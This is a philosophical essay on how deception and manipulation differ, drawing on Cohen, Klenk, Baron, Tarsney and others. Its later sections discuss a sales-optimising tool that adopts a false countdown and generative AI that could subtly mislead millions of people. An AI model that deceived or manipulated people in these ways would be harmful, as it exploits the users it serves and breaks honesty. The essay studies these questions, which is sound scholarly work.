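In one of Cohen's own examples, A tells B something false and so implausible that B would not normally believe it. But B reasons that A would never dare to say it unless it were true, and so believes it, as A planned. Cohen denies that A has deceived B, because B was convinced by a misjudgement about A's boldness and not by the statement itself. Most people would probably say that A had deceived B rather cleverly. That is the natural verdict on an evidence-based account, because A's willingness to make the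 statement was the misleading evidence.

On such an account, the company might deceive one buyer with the blue pill and only manipulate another. The first has noticed that sedatives are often blue and infers that a blue pill is probably a real sedative. She treats the colour as weak evidence, and the company has misled her with it. The second simply finds the blue packet soothing and forms a good opinion of what is inside, without treating the colour as evidence of anything. This difference is slightly awkward, but accepting it seems better than denying that the fugitive deceives his pursuers.

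Cohen also argues that deception is normally worse than manipulation. He says we have a negative duty not to tell people falsehoods, whereas a duty to make sure that they judge well would be positive, and positive duties are either weaker or not duties at all. On his view, much manipulation needs no excuse, such as smiling to ease a conversation or waiting for a good moment to ask a favour. Someone who never did these things would be hard to live with. Fallis objects that, if Cohen were right, much of what now happens on the internet would be a moral improvement on old-fashioned deception. Fallis's own definition does not support the claim that deception is worse.

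The argument about duties has a further problem. The company chooses blue because blue will mislead its customers, which goes beyond failing to help them judge well. Cohen is right that every pill must have a colour, but the company could choose the colour for another reason, such as the cost of the dye.

### Whether all manipulation is deceptive

If the company manipulates its customers without deceiving them, then not all manipulation is deceptive. But since the verdict on the blue pill is disputed, it would be better to have a case in which the target believes nothing false. Bělohrad thinks that there are no such cases. In his 2023 article, Cohen reconstructs Bělohrad's argument as follows:

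1. All manipulators conceal their true intentions.
2. Concealing them gives the target a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind, which is deception.

Cohen rejects both premises. Against the claim about concealment, he describes a mother who responds to a trifling decision about her daughter's own life by asking how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter clearly sees what her mother is doing, and reluctantly admits that it tends to work on her. In another example, Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants Samson to tell her things he would rather keep to himself. Samson knows why she is wearing it and mostly tells her.

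Cohen's example of flattery is less clear. Dan feels lazy and wants John to solve a maths problem for him, so he says he finds it a bit too difficult but John will manage it in no time. John knows he has a weakness for flattery. But Dan has still said something untrue about himself, and John may well believe it.

Bělohrad has two replies. He grants that targets sometimes see through a manipulator, but thinks the important question is whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about what she intends. The mother could hardly announce, "I am now going to make you feel guilty so that you'll give in." Cohen answers that this is the wrong test. Announcing a guilt trip is different from carrying one out, so it isn't surprising that the announcement has no effect. Deception depends on what the daughter believes, and she believes nothing false. Besides, some manipulators can be explicit, as a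 nagging teenager is.

Bělohrad's other reply is that open manipulation is really coercion. The thought is presumably that if a person sees what is happening and still can't resist, the other person must be forcing her. Cohen concentrates on seduction and gives several reasons why this can't be right:

- Coercion normally excuses. A husband who has been unfaithful would then have a complete defence if he could show that the other person had openly seduced him.
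- Two people can openly seduce each other. A wife seduces her husband to keep him at home, so he starts pretending that he has to go out, and she sees through this and carries on. It makes little sense to say that they are coercing each other.
- Drug companies often choose attractive people as sales representatives. Doctors know exactly what the representatives want, and the pleasant attention still affects what they prescribe. Nobody would say that the representatives coerce them.

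He adds that people usually have more control over an influence when they know about it. So if the mother coerces her daughter by openly making her feel guilty, doing it secretly would be even more coercive, and the hidden cases would be coercion too.

These replies are convincing, and the open guilt trip is a strong counterexample. It relies only on the judgement that guilt trips are manipulative, which hardly anyone disputes. Many people who guilt-trip others probably deceive them by exaggerating how hurt they are, but the mother could be as hurt as she sounds and still be guilt-tripping her daughter.

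The other premise is about manipulators who do hide their intentions. In his 2025 book, Cohen describes Daphne, who wants Gabby to choose option D. Gabby is indifferent between A and D, so Daphne can't count on her to pick D. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B. Once Gabby is used to B, moving to C seems sensible, and after a while so does moving to D. Daphne argues honestly at every step, but she never mentions that she wanted Gabby to end up at D from the beginning.

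Gabby doesn't know about the plan, but she doesn't necessarily believe that there isn't one. If the question never occurs to her, she is only ignorant, like the wife whose husband hid the newspaper. Cohen, following Thomas Carson, thinks that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Daphne might therefore be deceiving Gabby if she were Gabby's financial adviser, but not if she is only an acquaintance with an interest in the outcome. Cohen also thinks that a general duty to disclose our intentions would violate our privacy.

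Manipulators can hide even less than Daphne does. According to research that Cohen cites, people who want to jump the queue for a photocopier succeed more often if they give a reason, and "because I have to make some copies" works just as well as a real one. The person who says this is telling the truth and is open about wanting to go first, and he conceals only that he is relying on the effect of the word "because".

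Cohen's main example against the second premise is harder to judge. Isaac has had a stroke, and the slight disability it left makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole is about to buy a shelf when she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry and that he is fond of her. She goes to him and says that she really needs a new shelf. Before she can finish, he offers to come and take measurements. Isaac assumes that she came because she wanted help, but her aim was to make him feel better by letting him help. Cohen says that Nicole has manipulated Isaac but has not deceived him, since she told him nothing untrue and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

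Unlike in Gabby's case, the target has a false belief, and Nicole's plan depends on it. Isaac would hardly feel useful if he knew that the shelf was a kindness to him. Cohen himself says that Nicole intentionally gave him this belief, so on the traditional definition she deceived him, however kindly. Cohen can avoid this result only by adding that people deceive us only where we are entitled to the truth. That view is respectable, but someone who doesn't already hold it has little reason to accept his verdict that Nicole didn't deceive Isaac. Cohen doesn't need that verdict, though, because open guilt trips are enough to show that not all manipulation is deceptive.

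### Whether all deception is manipulative

The opposite view, that deception is a special case of manipulation, is more popular. It seems to follow from the trickery account, since a false belief is a plain example of a faulty mental state, and Noggle wrote in 2020 that the account tends to treat deception this way. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville defended the same view in 2019 on different grounds. They argued that when the target is uncertain, a deceiver need not add a false premise to the target's reasoning but must manipulate her response. Cohen quotes them as concluding that manipulation is deception when it is purposeful and covert, and simply manipulation when it is not covert.

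Without qualification, the formula "purposeful and covert" is too broad. Daphne's plan was both, but she left Gabby with no false belief. Krstić reports that he originally set out to explain deception as a kind of manipulation, but that arguments by Fallis and by Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte changed his mind.

Cohen offers three counterexamples to the claim that all deception is manipulative. The first assumes that deception can be unintentional and manipulation can't, so that unintentional deception isn't manipulation. Cohen regards the idea that deception can be unintentional as a minority view and doesn't rely on it. His other two counterexamples involve men called Larry and Smith.

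Larry lies compulsively about almost everything. He enjoys making up beautiful stories in answer to people's questions, and he doesn't care what effect the stories have. His listeners don't know this about him, and the stories are believable. Cohen argues that Larry deceives people, because he knowingly tells them falsehoods when they can expect the truth. But to manipulate people one must at least intend to influence them, and Larry doesn't.

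Larry clearly isn't manipulating anyone, but it is less clear whether he is deceiving anyone. He doesn't care whether people believe him, so he lacks the intention that the traditional definition requires. According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have recently argued that lying doesn't require an intent to deceive. If they are right, Larry could be lying without deceiving or manipulating anyone.

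Cohen's own view of deception makes the case of Larry harder for him to use. In 2018 he held that deception requires intention, and so concluded that Paul did not deceive Mary. He repeats that verdict in the 2023 article, shortly before he introduces Larry. But Larry no more plans for his listeners to form false beliefs than Paul planned for Mary to. Cohen could answer that Larry asserts falsehoods, whereas Paul may have asserted nothing false. Deception would then depend on what a person says rather than on what he intends others to believe. The case therefore gives anyone who accepts the traditional definition little reason to abandon it.

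### A lie to make someone go away

Smith has woken up in a very bad mood and doesn't want to talk to anybody. At a street corner, a passer-by asks him whether this street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but he thinks a truthful reply might lead to another question, so he snaps "No clue!" and the passer-by walks on.

This is deception on almost any definition, since Smith intends the passer-by to believe, falsely, that Smith doesn't know. Cohen claims it isn't manipulation, because manipulators engage with their targets' minds. They pay attention to their targets, play with them and give them a part in some scheme. Smith has no scheme, and he gives the passer-by as little attention as he can. Cohen compares a crude lie to forcibly turning someone's head so that she can't see what is in front of her, which would make it more like coercion than manipulation.

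Cohen appeals to how manipulation typically looks and feels, and he admits that without a proper theory of manipulation his analysis is strongly suggestive but not decisive. His argument may also be circular, since Noggle can say that Cohen took his list of typical features from elaborate manipulators like Iago, and that a simple manipulator would naturally lack them.

The story raises a further difficulty, because Smith does steer what the passer-by does. He lies so that the passer-by will ask nothing more and go away. Bruno's 5% lie works the same way, by giving Ines a false belief that leads her to do what he wants. If Bruno manipulates Ines, it isn't obvious why Smith doesn't manipulate the passer-by.

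Cohen could reply that Bruno had to understand his target, because he had to know that Ines compares average costs, and a lie of 2% would not have worked. Smith needed to know very little. But Cohen says that a lie like Smith's requires *no* understanding of the other person's mind, and this doesn't fit his own example. Smith predicts that a true answer would invite a second question and that "No clue!" would not. That prediction requires a little understanding of the other person's mind, and Smith uses it to control what someone else does.

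We could change the story so that Smith makes no such prediction and just snaps at whoever speaks to him. But then it is doubtful that he intends the passer-by to believe anything. Cohen says in a footnote that "No clue!" might only mean "Get lost!", in which case it would not be a deceptive lie. So the less thought Smith puts into his answer, the less he seems to manipulate or deceive the passer-by.

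Even so, it sounds wrong to say that Smith manipulated the passer-by. Perhaps he did, but too little was at stake for anyone to say so. If the passer-by had a sick child with him and was looking for the hospital, however, "No clue!" would be a terrible thing to say without sounding any more manipulative. Suppose instead that he is looking for the market and Smith sees that he is in a hurry. Smith tells him that the market has moved across town and that he can just catch the tram if he runs. This does sound like manipulation, though the stakes are low again. Our judgement seems to depend on how much Smith does to influence the man, as Cohen says it should, and not on how much harm he does.

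So Smith probably uses deception to steer the passer-by's action without manipulating him. Todd and Rudinow said the same of the man who sends drivers to Minsk for a dollar a car. A defender of the trickery account can still insist that Smith manipulates the passer-by very slightly, and nothing in the story rules this out. Smith's case is a better counterexample than Larry's, but not nearly as good as the open guilt trip is for manipulation without deception.

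Sunstein's mother may be at least as good a case as Smith, since she certainly intended her husband to believe her. The trickery account implies that she manipulated him, which seems to count against it. She wasn't trying to get him to do anything, but that alone can't explain why she didn't manipulate him, because Paul wasn't trying to get Mary to do anything either. The difference seems to be that Paul played on Mary's pity, while Sunstein's mother only told her husband something untrue.

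Nobody denies that some influences are both deceptive and manipulative, so one sound counterexample in each direction is enough to establish Cohen's conclusion that the two concepts partly overlap. Philosophers have often treated lying as the model of manipulation, but Cohen suggests that misleading someone with the truth is much closer to it. A liar can simply state a falsehood, while someone who misleads with the truth has to plan how her target will interpret it. Mary had to foresee that John would hear a remark about Valentino's illness as an answer to his question and draw the wrong conclusion himself.

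Most philosophers who have compared lying with misleading think that lying is worse. Clea Rees argues that misleading is worse, because someone who misleads betrays the listener's trust in what people imply as well as in what they assert. Cohen proposes a different reason, that misleading adds the wrong of manipulation to the wrong of deception. But this reason holds only if manipulation is wrong in such cases, and Cohen denies that it is wrong in general.

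The table compares eight cases. The verdicts on deception and manipulation are Cohen's for his examples, and follow ordinary usage for Iago and Sunstein's mother.

| Case | False belief? | Steered choice? | Deception? | Manipulation? | Who disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago turns Othello against Desdemona | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No obvious dissenter |
| A mother openly makes her daughter feel guilty | No | Yes | No | Yes | Bělohrad, who would call it coercion |
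| Daphne leads Gabby to D by honest steps | No | Yes | No | Yes | Bělohrad, who would call it deception; the trickery account implies that it isn't manipulation |
| A company makes its tranquillisers blue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Krstić and the traditional definition, on which it is deception |
| Nicole asks Isaac for a shelf | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Bělohrad and the traditional definition, on which it is deception |
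| Larry tells beautiful lies | Yes | No | Yes | No | The traditional definition, on which it isn't deception |
| Smith snaps "No clue!" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The trickery account, on which it is manipulation |
| Sunstein's mother hides the diagnosis | Yes | No | Yes | No | The trickery account, on which it is manipulation |

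## How much intention a manipulator needs

On the traditional definition, nobody can deceive by accident, which is why Steffi only misled Paul about the talk on "Lewis and the Christians". It is less clear whether people can manipulate by accident. Philosophers have proposed at least four mental requirements, which run roughly from strict to loose:

1. Noggle's 1996 account requires an intention to lead the target astray, for example into a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
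2. Marcia Baron requires an intention to get the target to do something, together with recklessness about the means.
3. Kate Manne requires an intention or motive to influence the target, but the manipulator need not be aware of it.
4. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, requires that the manipulator aim to influence the target without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to her.

The order is only rough, because Baron also allows that manipulators may be unaware of what they intend.

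### Intentions the manipulator may not notice

The strictest requirement fits Iago, who knows that his story about Desdemona is false, but it doesn't fit a standard example of manipulation in which Mike makes his daughter Janice feel so guilty that she cancels her trip. In the version Klenk quotes, Mike thinks it is appropriate for Janice to feel extremely guilty about worrying her parents, so by his own standards he doesn't intend to lead her astray. We could judge Janice's guilt by objective standards instead, but then the requirement would no longer be about what Mike intends.

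Baron's requirement does cover Mike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2014 that a person manipulates if she aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it. Baron calls this the *mens rea* of manipulation, the legal term for a guilty mind. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson divide it into a positive part, that the manipulator is trying to get the target to do something, and a negative part, that she has too little concern for the target as an agent. Mike wants Janice to stay at home, and he pays little attention to her right to decide.

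In a 2003 paper, Baron described manipulativeness as a vice of excess: trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence what others do. A host who won't try to stop a drunk guest from driving home has the opposite vice. But according to the encyclopedia, someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop is also trying too hard, and he isn't manipulating her. The 2014 requirement has a similar problem, since a robber can meet it without manipulating anyone. He wants something and shows too little concern for his victim as an agent.

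Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says she didn't mean to and hadn't realised she was doing it. Baron thinks this sounds strange because it treats manipulation as something people can do unintentionally. It would not be strange to say, "I'm sorry, I hadn't realised I was nagging you." It seems impossible to manipulate a friend without being after anything. But people can easily be after something without thinking of what they do as manipulation, and Baron's requirement of intention allows for this.

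Manne goes further with the case of Joan, whose extravagant gifts make her neglectful relatives feel guilty. As Manne describes them, the gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to cause guilt, although Joan doesn't consciously intend to cause any. Manne also discusses Neal, a character in David Foster Wallace's story "Good Old Neon", who tries hard to stop being manipulative but can't.

If Joan's gifts became more lavish whenever the relatives stayed away, and stopped once they began to visit, this would be good evidence of a motive, even if she sincerely denied having it. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious intention can still refuse to call Joan manipulative. But on that view, people for whom manipulation has become a habit, or part of a personality disorder, would often not be manipulating anyone either.

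Young children are a useful test case for all four requirements. Suppose a three-year-old has learned that her father gives her a biscuit when she cries. Nothing is wrong, but she checks that he is in the room and then bursts into tears.

- On Noggle's requirement, she would have to intend her father to feel more pity than he should, which is probably too complicated for her.
- On Baron's, she clearly wants him to do something. But calling her reckless suggests that she could have shown more respect for his freedom to decide, and she hardly knows that he has any.
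- On Manne's, she need not be able to say what she is up to, as long as wanting the biscuit is what makes her cry.
- On Klenk's, it is enough that she wants the biscuit and doesn't care whether her tears show her father a reason to give her one.

According to the encyclopedia, it is counterintuitive to say that children can't act manipulatively, and this counts against Noggle's requirement. Klenk's requirement fits the girl most easily, though she may not be able to disregard reasons before she knows what reasons are.

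### Klenk's argument against hidden influence

Klenk developed his account in reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. He argues that hiddenness is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. It is not sufficient because we often fail to notice influences that nobody is trying to hide, such as a nurse's work during our operation. Klenk confines this point to a footnote because he takes his opponents to claim only that manipulation must be hidden.

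He offers several cases of open manipulation against that claim. In one, from Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of being drunk, and is open about why he is doing it. After a stressful event she relapses, her work suffers, and Adams gets the job. In a case of Klenk's own, Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but she begins to doubt her decision.

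Klenk also argues, without relying on such cases, that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. If it did, an influence would stop being manipulation as soon as the target saw through it. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model, and the buyer realises that the salesman is playing on his pride. Klenk rejects the conclusion that there was no manipulation, for three reasons. Whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what he did, not on how alert the buyer was. The view also suggests that victims who could have noticed the influence are partly at fault. And it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating the manipulators.

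The first reason is weaker than it looks. Someone can behave manipulatively without manipulating anyone, as Irving does when his nagging fails, and the salesman may be doing the same. Klenk recognises this distinction but takes his opponents to be defining manipulative behaviour. They could reply that *trying* to hide the influence is enough. That would cover the salesman's case but not that of Adams, who isn't trying to hide anything.

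Klenk admits that hiddenness was useful for separating manipulation from coercion. If the target can see the influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Klenk calls this the *demarcation dilemma*, and anyone who gives up hiddenness needs another way to resolve it.

### Carelessness, persuasion and coercion

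Klenk's way out is to define manipulation as careless influence. On his definition, a person manipulates someone if and only if two conditions hold:

- She aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- She disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The test for manipulation is whether a person would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Bruno would have, because his aim in telling Ines that the risk of theft was 5% was to sell her a policy.

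A manipulator can be "careless" in this sense and still plan carefully. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, gives the example of Iago, who schemes with great care but is negligent about Othello's reasons. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth enough to want to hide it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, prefers the word "indifference" to avoid suggesting that manipulators are lazy.

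The definition separates manipulation from rational persuasion quite well. Rick, the charity worker, gives Valerie an argument because he thinks it shows her a reason to donate. Gorin describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, and wins office by giving them good arguments for protecting it. It is hard to find a mistake in the voters' reasoning, but Klenk can still say that the politician manipulates them if he chose the arguments only because they would win votes. The same explanation works for James, who drove his cousin Jacques to suicide with excellent arguments for atheism.

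Coercion is a harder case, and Klenk has given two different answers about whether it counts as manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he allows manipulation to include coercion. On this view, a coercer is a manipulator who also uses force, for example, and diminishes the victim's agency. But Jongepier and Klenk claim that coercers care about reasons and manipulators do not. A robber relies on his victim to see that a threat to her life is a good reason to hand over the money. He couldn't coerce someone who was incapable of responding to reasons, though he could still harm her.

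If relying on reasons means that the robber isn't a manipulator, as this second answer says, then Irving isn't one either, although the account is supposed to cover emotional blackmail. His threat to sulk works only if Tonya sees it as a reason to do X, so he relies on her in the same way. Jongepier and Klenk themselves point out that pressure creates reasons and that the people who use it count on this.

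The first answer is more consistent. Most robbers would presumably be just as happy to pick the victim's pocket. They make threats because threats work, which makes them careless by Klenk's test. But then force and the loss of agency, rather than carelessness, separate coercion from other manipulation, and a defender of almost any other account could add the same conditions.

### Whether carelessness covers too much

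Klenk raises the objection that his definition counts too many influences as manipulative. Shopkeepers seldom aim to show customers reasons to buy. Parents often use whatever works to get small children to do things, because the children don't yet understand the reasons. Officials who design nudges may care a great deal about whether people have good reasons to eat salad, but not about whether the salad's position reveals those reasons. Klenk accepts that the parents and officials act manipulatively, but replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition. He suspects that parents are often justified.

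This reply answers the objection that the account implies too many people act wrongly, but not the objection that its definition of manipulation is too broad. The man who wears cologne on a date doesn't care whether the smell gives his date a reason to like him. On Klenk's definition, he is manipulating her, though permissibly, but most people would say he isn't manipulating her.

Klenk can't easily dismiss such verdicts, because he relies on them to argue against his rivals. In his 2024 article, he rejects several other criteria partly because they classify too many influences as manipulation. One of his examples of a harmless influence is dressing up for a job interview, but a candidate may well wear a suit only because it works. Klenk might reply that a suit shows that the candidate takes the job seriously, which is a reason to hire him. That reply is plausible if the candidate wears the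 suit to show this, but not if he would have worn it regardless of what it showed.

### An algorithm that keeps whatever works

The disagreement about intention matters most for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and page designs, and keeps whichever increase a targeted behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. Websites already do something similar in A/B testing, where they show different designs to different visitors and compare the results. Klenk mentions tools that automatically adopt the best-performing design.

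Suppose Bruno installs such a tool and asks it to increase sales of his bicycle insurance. It generates three versions of his page and shows each to 1,000 people.

| Version of the page | Buyers per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|
| States the price and the true risk of theft | 20 |
| Adds a countdown falsely stating that the offer ends in ten minutes | 45 |
| Labels the refusal button "No, I don't care about my bicycle" | 35 |

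The tool adopts the countdown. Ines sees it, panics and buys a policy. If Bruno had put the countdown there to rush her, most people would say he had manipulated her.

The tool has no view of what Ines ought to believe or feel, so it can't intend to lead her astray. It also lacks the intention that Baron requires, unless a sales target counts as one. Manne's requirement is no easier for the tool to meet, because a motive that Joan doesn't notice is still a motive. It is less clear whether the tool meets Klenk's requirement.

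#### The algorithm does not manipulate

The simplest answer is that manipulation requires intent, so the tool doesn't manipulate anyone. According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably find both this answer and its opposite, that manipulation requires no state of mind at all, unappealing.

Klenk makes the simple answer easier to accept by separating *acting manipulatively* from *being manipulated*. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's belief about Desdemona would seem no less manipulated if Iago had been a machine, but Othello would not have been manipulated if the belief had come from a bad dream. So Ines may have been manipulated even if the tool didn't act manipulatively, provided the false countdown denied her something she was entitled to.

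This proposal needs to explain what sellers owe their customers and what "in the right way" means. If employers unjustly shut a woman out of well-paid work and she takes a badly paid job, the injustice explains her choice, but it would be odd to say she was manipulated into it.

#### The designers manipulate

Another answer is that Bruno manipulates Ines and the tool is only his instrument. This is clearly right if he wrote the countdown himself. If he suspected that the tool would produce something like it and chose not to look, he was reckless, and Baron's requirement covers him. If the possibility never occurred to him but should have, he was negligent. The encyclopedia suggests loosening the requirement to include negligence, so that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it.

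Klenk's account gives a similar result without relying on what Bruno should have foreseen. Bruno wanted more sales and didn't mind how he got them. Klenk applies the same test to the makers of Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The makers are manipulating users if they would have sent the reminders just to keep people using the app, even if the reminders gave users no reason to meditate.

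Baron's strange apology sounds natural when Bruno says, "I'm sorry, I didn't realise that my website was manipulating you." This suggests that ordinary speakers would say a website manipulates people even when its owner didn't intend it to. It gives less support to the claim that *Bruno* manipulated Ines, since he seems to be apologising for something the website did.

Blaming the designers also fails to cover some cases. Suppose Bruno forbids false statements and reviews every version, but the tool starts sending its offers after midnight because tired people are easier to sell to. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, Bruno wasn't negligent, though the effect on a tired customer is the same as if he had been. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Klenk cites, argue that AI-driven manipulation may be "emergent", meaning that it can't be traced to what any human user intended.

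#### The algorithm manipulates in a looser sense

Pepp and her co-authors explore three ways to say that software itself manipulates. The encyclopedia cites them for one of these, the idea that technologies manipulate in a looser sense. A detective may say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without thinking that the room has a mind, because the evidence can serve the same purpose as a witness's testimony. Similarly, it may be useful to say that software manipulates people even if, strictly speaking, it can't.

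Pepp and her co-authors make a preliminary case for a different approach, which is to ask what we need the concept of manipulation for. If it is meant to help us identify and reduce certain worrying influences, and our present concept leaves out software that exerts them, we could improve the concept by widening it.

They also consider whether the ordinary concept of manipulation already covers machines. Barnhill's definition, for instance, describes the effect on the target and doesn't mention the manipulator's state of mind. But this definition seems too broad. In one of their cases, Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her.

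They therefore add that a behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that kind of influence. The mud fails this condition because its tendency to frighten people doesn't help explain why it is there. Joan's lavish gifts meet it because their tendency to cause guilt helps explain why she gives them. Facebook's advertising algorithm also meets it because it chooses advertisements partly by how likely a user is to respond to them.

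Bruno's countdown also meets the condition, since it is on the page because it gets people to buy. But the plain page would have met it too if it had sold best. The condition excludes accidents, but the definition it is combined with has to distinguish a false countdown from an honest price.

#### The influence is only manipulation-like

According to the encyclopedia, Sven Nyholm suggests that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences. People speaking loosely call software manipulative, whereas Nyholm only likens its influence to manipulation. The wording makes little difference to Ines, because either way she has fallen for a false countdown and any complaint she makes has to be against a person.

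### Whether software can be careless

According to Klenk, the tool may really manipulate Ines, because nothing in it is concerned with giving her reasons. Whether this answer works depends on what it means not to care. A stone that rolls towards a walker doesn't care about him, but nobody would call it careless. Calling someone careless usually means that she could have paid attention to something but didn't. In this sense Bruno is careless and his software isn't. Jongepier and Klenk don't settle whether manipulators need the capacity to follow norms of care. If they need it, software can't manipulate, and the three-year-old is a borderline case.

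To get round this, Klenk suggested in 2024 replacing the manipulator's aims with the *function* of the influence. A "watch next video" button has the function of keeping people watching. If it doesn't also have the function of revealing reasons to them, it is manipulative, whatever anyone intended.

This reading no longer requires the ability to care, but it makes the account even broader. A musical box above a cot has the function of calming the baby, not of showing it reasons to be calm, so on this reading the box manipulates the baby. Klenk sees a similar danger for generative AI. If all of it turned out to be manipulative, the account could not separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

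His earlier paper came close to that conclusion. He argued there that most artificially intelligent machines can't understand causes, let alone how one thing can be a reason for another, and that this may be an obstacle in principle to their influencing people without manipulating them. Chatbots can now explain the reasons for and against buying insurance, whether or not they understand them. On the functional reading, neither that ability nor a lack of understanding settles whether a chatbot is manipulative. A chatbot that could explain Ines's reasons well would still be manipulative if its function were to sell policies by whatever words worked best.

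Klenk also proposes a practical test, which compares what a system does with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of indifference. Bruno's tool fails the test because a page meant to inform Ines would have told her the true risk and left out the false countdown. But if the plain page had sold best and the tool had kept it, the test would have shown no difference, and so no sign of manipulation. The tool would still have chosen the page for its sales and not for what it told people, so it would still have been indifferent by Klenk's definition.

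The definition and the test give different results here because we care about a person's motives even when her arguments are good. The politician who privately cares nothing for the environment seems to be using his voters. If a program kept an accurate page because it sold well, it is much harder to see what Ines could object to, except that the program might replace the page tomorrow.

That risk depends on the rule the program uses to choose. Suppose Bruno changes the rule so that a page must sell well *and* leave buyers able to state the true risk and the real deadline. The program would then reject the countdown. It cares about Ines no more than it did before, but its choices now depend partly on whether she has the facts she needs. So for software, "not caring" seems to describe how someone designed the selection rather than a state of mind. As with Iago, the question is still why the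 influence took the form it did.

Even the new rule would not exclude everything people call manipulative. Visitors who see the button "No, I don't care about my bicycle" can know the price, the risk and the deadline and still buy because they feel ashamed to click it. To exclude that page, Bruno would need to add a rule about pressure and decide how much pressure is acceptable.

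## Definitions that need no intention

Bruno told his program to keep only pages that left buyers able to state the true risk. He judged the pages by their effect on readers, not by what the program might be trying to do. Some writers also define deception and manipulation by AI systems by their effects on people. Others keep the words "intend" and "believe" but explain them as patterns of behaviour that a program can show. Both kinds of definition can apply to software without anyone first deciding whether it has a mind.

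*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that, in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

### Beliefs and choices that people would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a matching pair of definitions, which the journal *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025:

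- A statement is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further away from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour in that choice further away from the behaviour she would endorse under those same conditions.

A "statement" here is any piece of language that a system produces, however long. A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has all the available information relevant to the question or choice, and enough time to think it over, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

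Tarsney deliberately keeps these conditions modest. They don't include unlimited time or facts that nobody has made public, and they don't guarantee that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. This makes it possible, at least roughly, to put real people in semi-ideal conditions and find out what they think. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational and fully informed person would think, so someone would have to guess, and their guess would probably reflect their own opinions.

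A person's better-informed counterpart "endorses" a belief or choice if she would approve of it for someone in the person's actual position. She would usually believe or choose the same thing herself, but not always. For example, a patient's better-informed counterpart, who has already read everything, might see no need to get a second opinion before an operation herself, but would still endorse the patient's getting one.

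For beliefs, "further away" can be measured in probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a drug will help her, and would put it at 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 95%, because 95 is 35 points from 60 and she started only 30 points away. A statement that raises it to 80% is not deceptive, even though it overshoots 60%. For choices, Tarsney counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to lead someone to switch from the option she would otherwise have chosen to one she would rank lower under semi-ideal conditions.

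Both definitions compare people with their own better-informed selves and not with the truth. Tarsney's reason is that a system designed to leave people with justified beliefs might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines, so that they go on believing, justifiably, that vaccines are generally safe. He doesn't want AI systems to treat people in this way, partly because their developers would then be deciding what everyone ought to believe. His standard also gives a clear verdict on Anna, who kept facts about fetal development from Bob because she thought they would mislead him. If Bob would be more wary of her position after seeing those facts and thinking about them, she has deceived him, whether or not her position is correct. (Tarsney means the definition for AI, but nothing in it depends on who is speaking.)

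### Why AI should meet a stricter standard

A great deal of ordinary human talk is deceptive by this test. Tarsney gives the example of a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. People tolerate this, and he thinks they can do so without much harm because they expect it of each other and adjust for it. People are also roughly equal in intelligence and skill with words, which limits what anyone can gain by subtle deception.

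Tarsney argues that neither safeguard is reliable with AI. A system can write a different message for each of millions of people, and future systems may find ways to mislead them without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to trust such systems blindly. Tarsney says he relies so heavily on navigation apps that one could easily send him past particular billboards. Competing persuaders may not cancel each other out, since a political party might gain an advantage just by getting a new system a few months before its rivals.

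These reasons concern scale, skill and trust, all of which a large advertising agency also has to some degree. So they may support a stricter standard for all mass persuasion, with AI as the most urgent case. But Tarsney also cites Owain Evans and colleagues, who point out that strict rules may be easier to enforce on AI, since AI systems might meet them more consistently than people and would be cheaper to monitor.

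### Two chatbots and plan A

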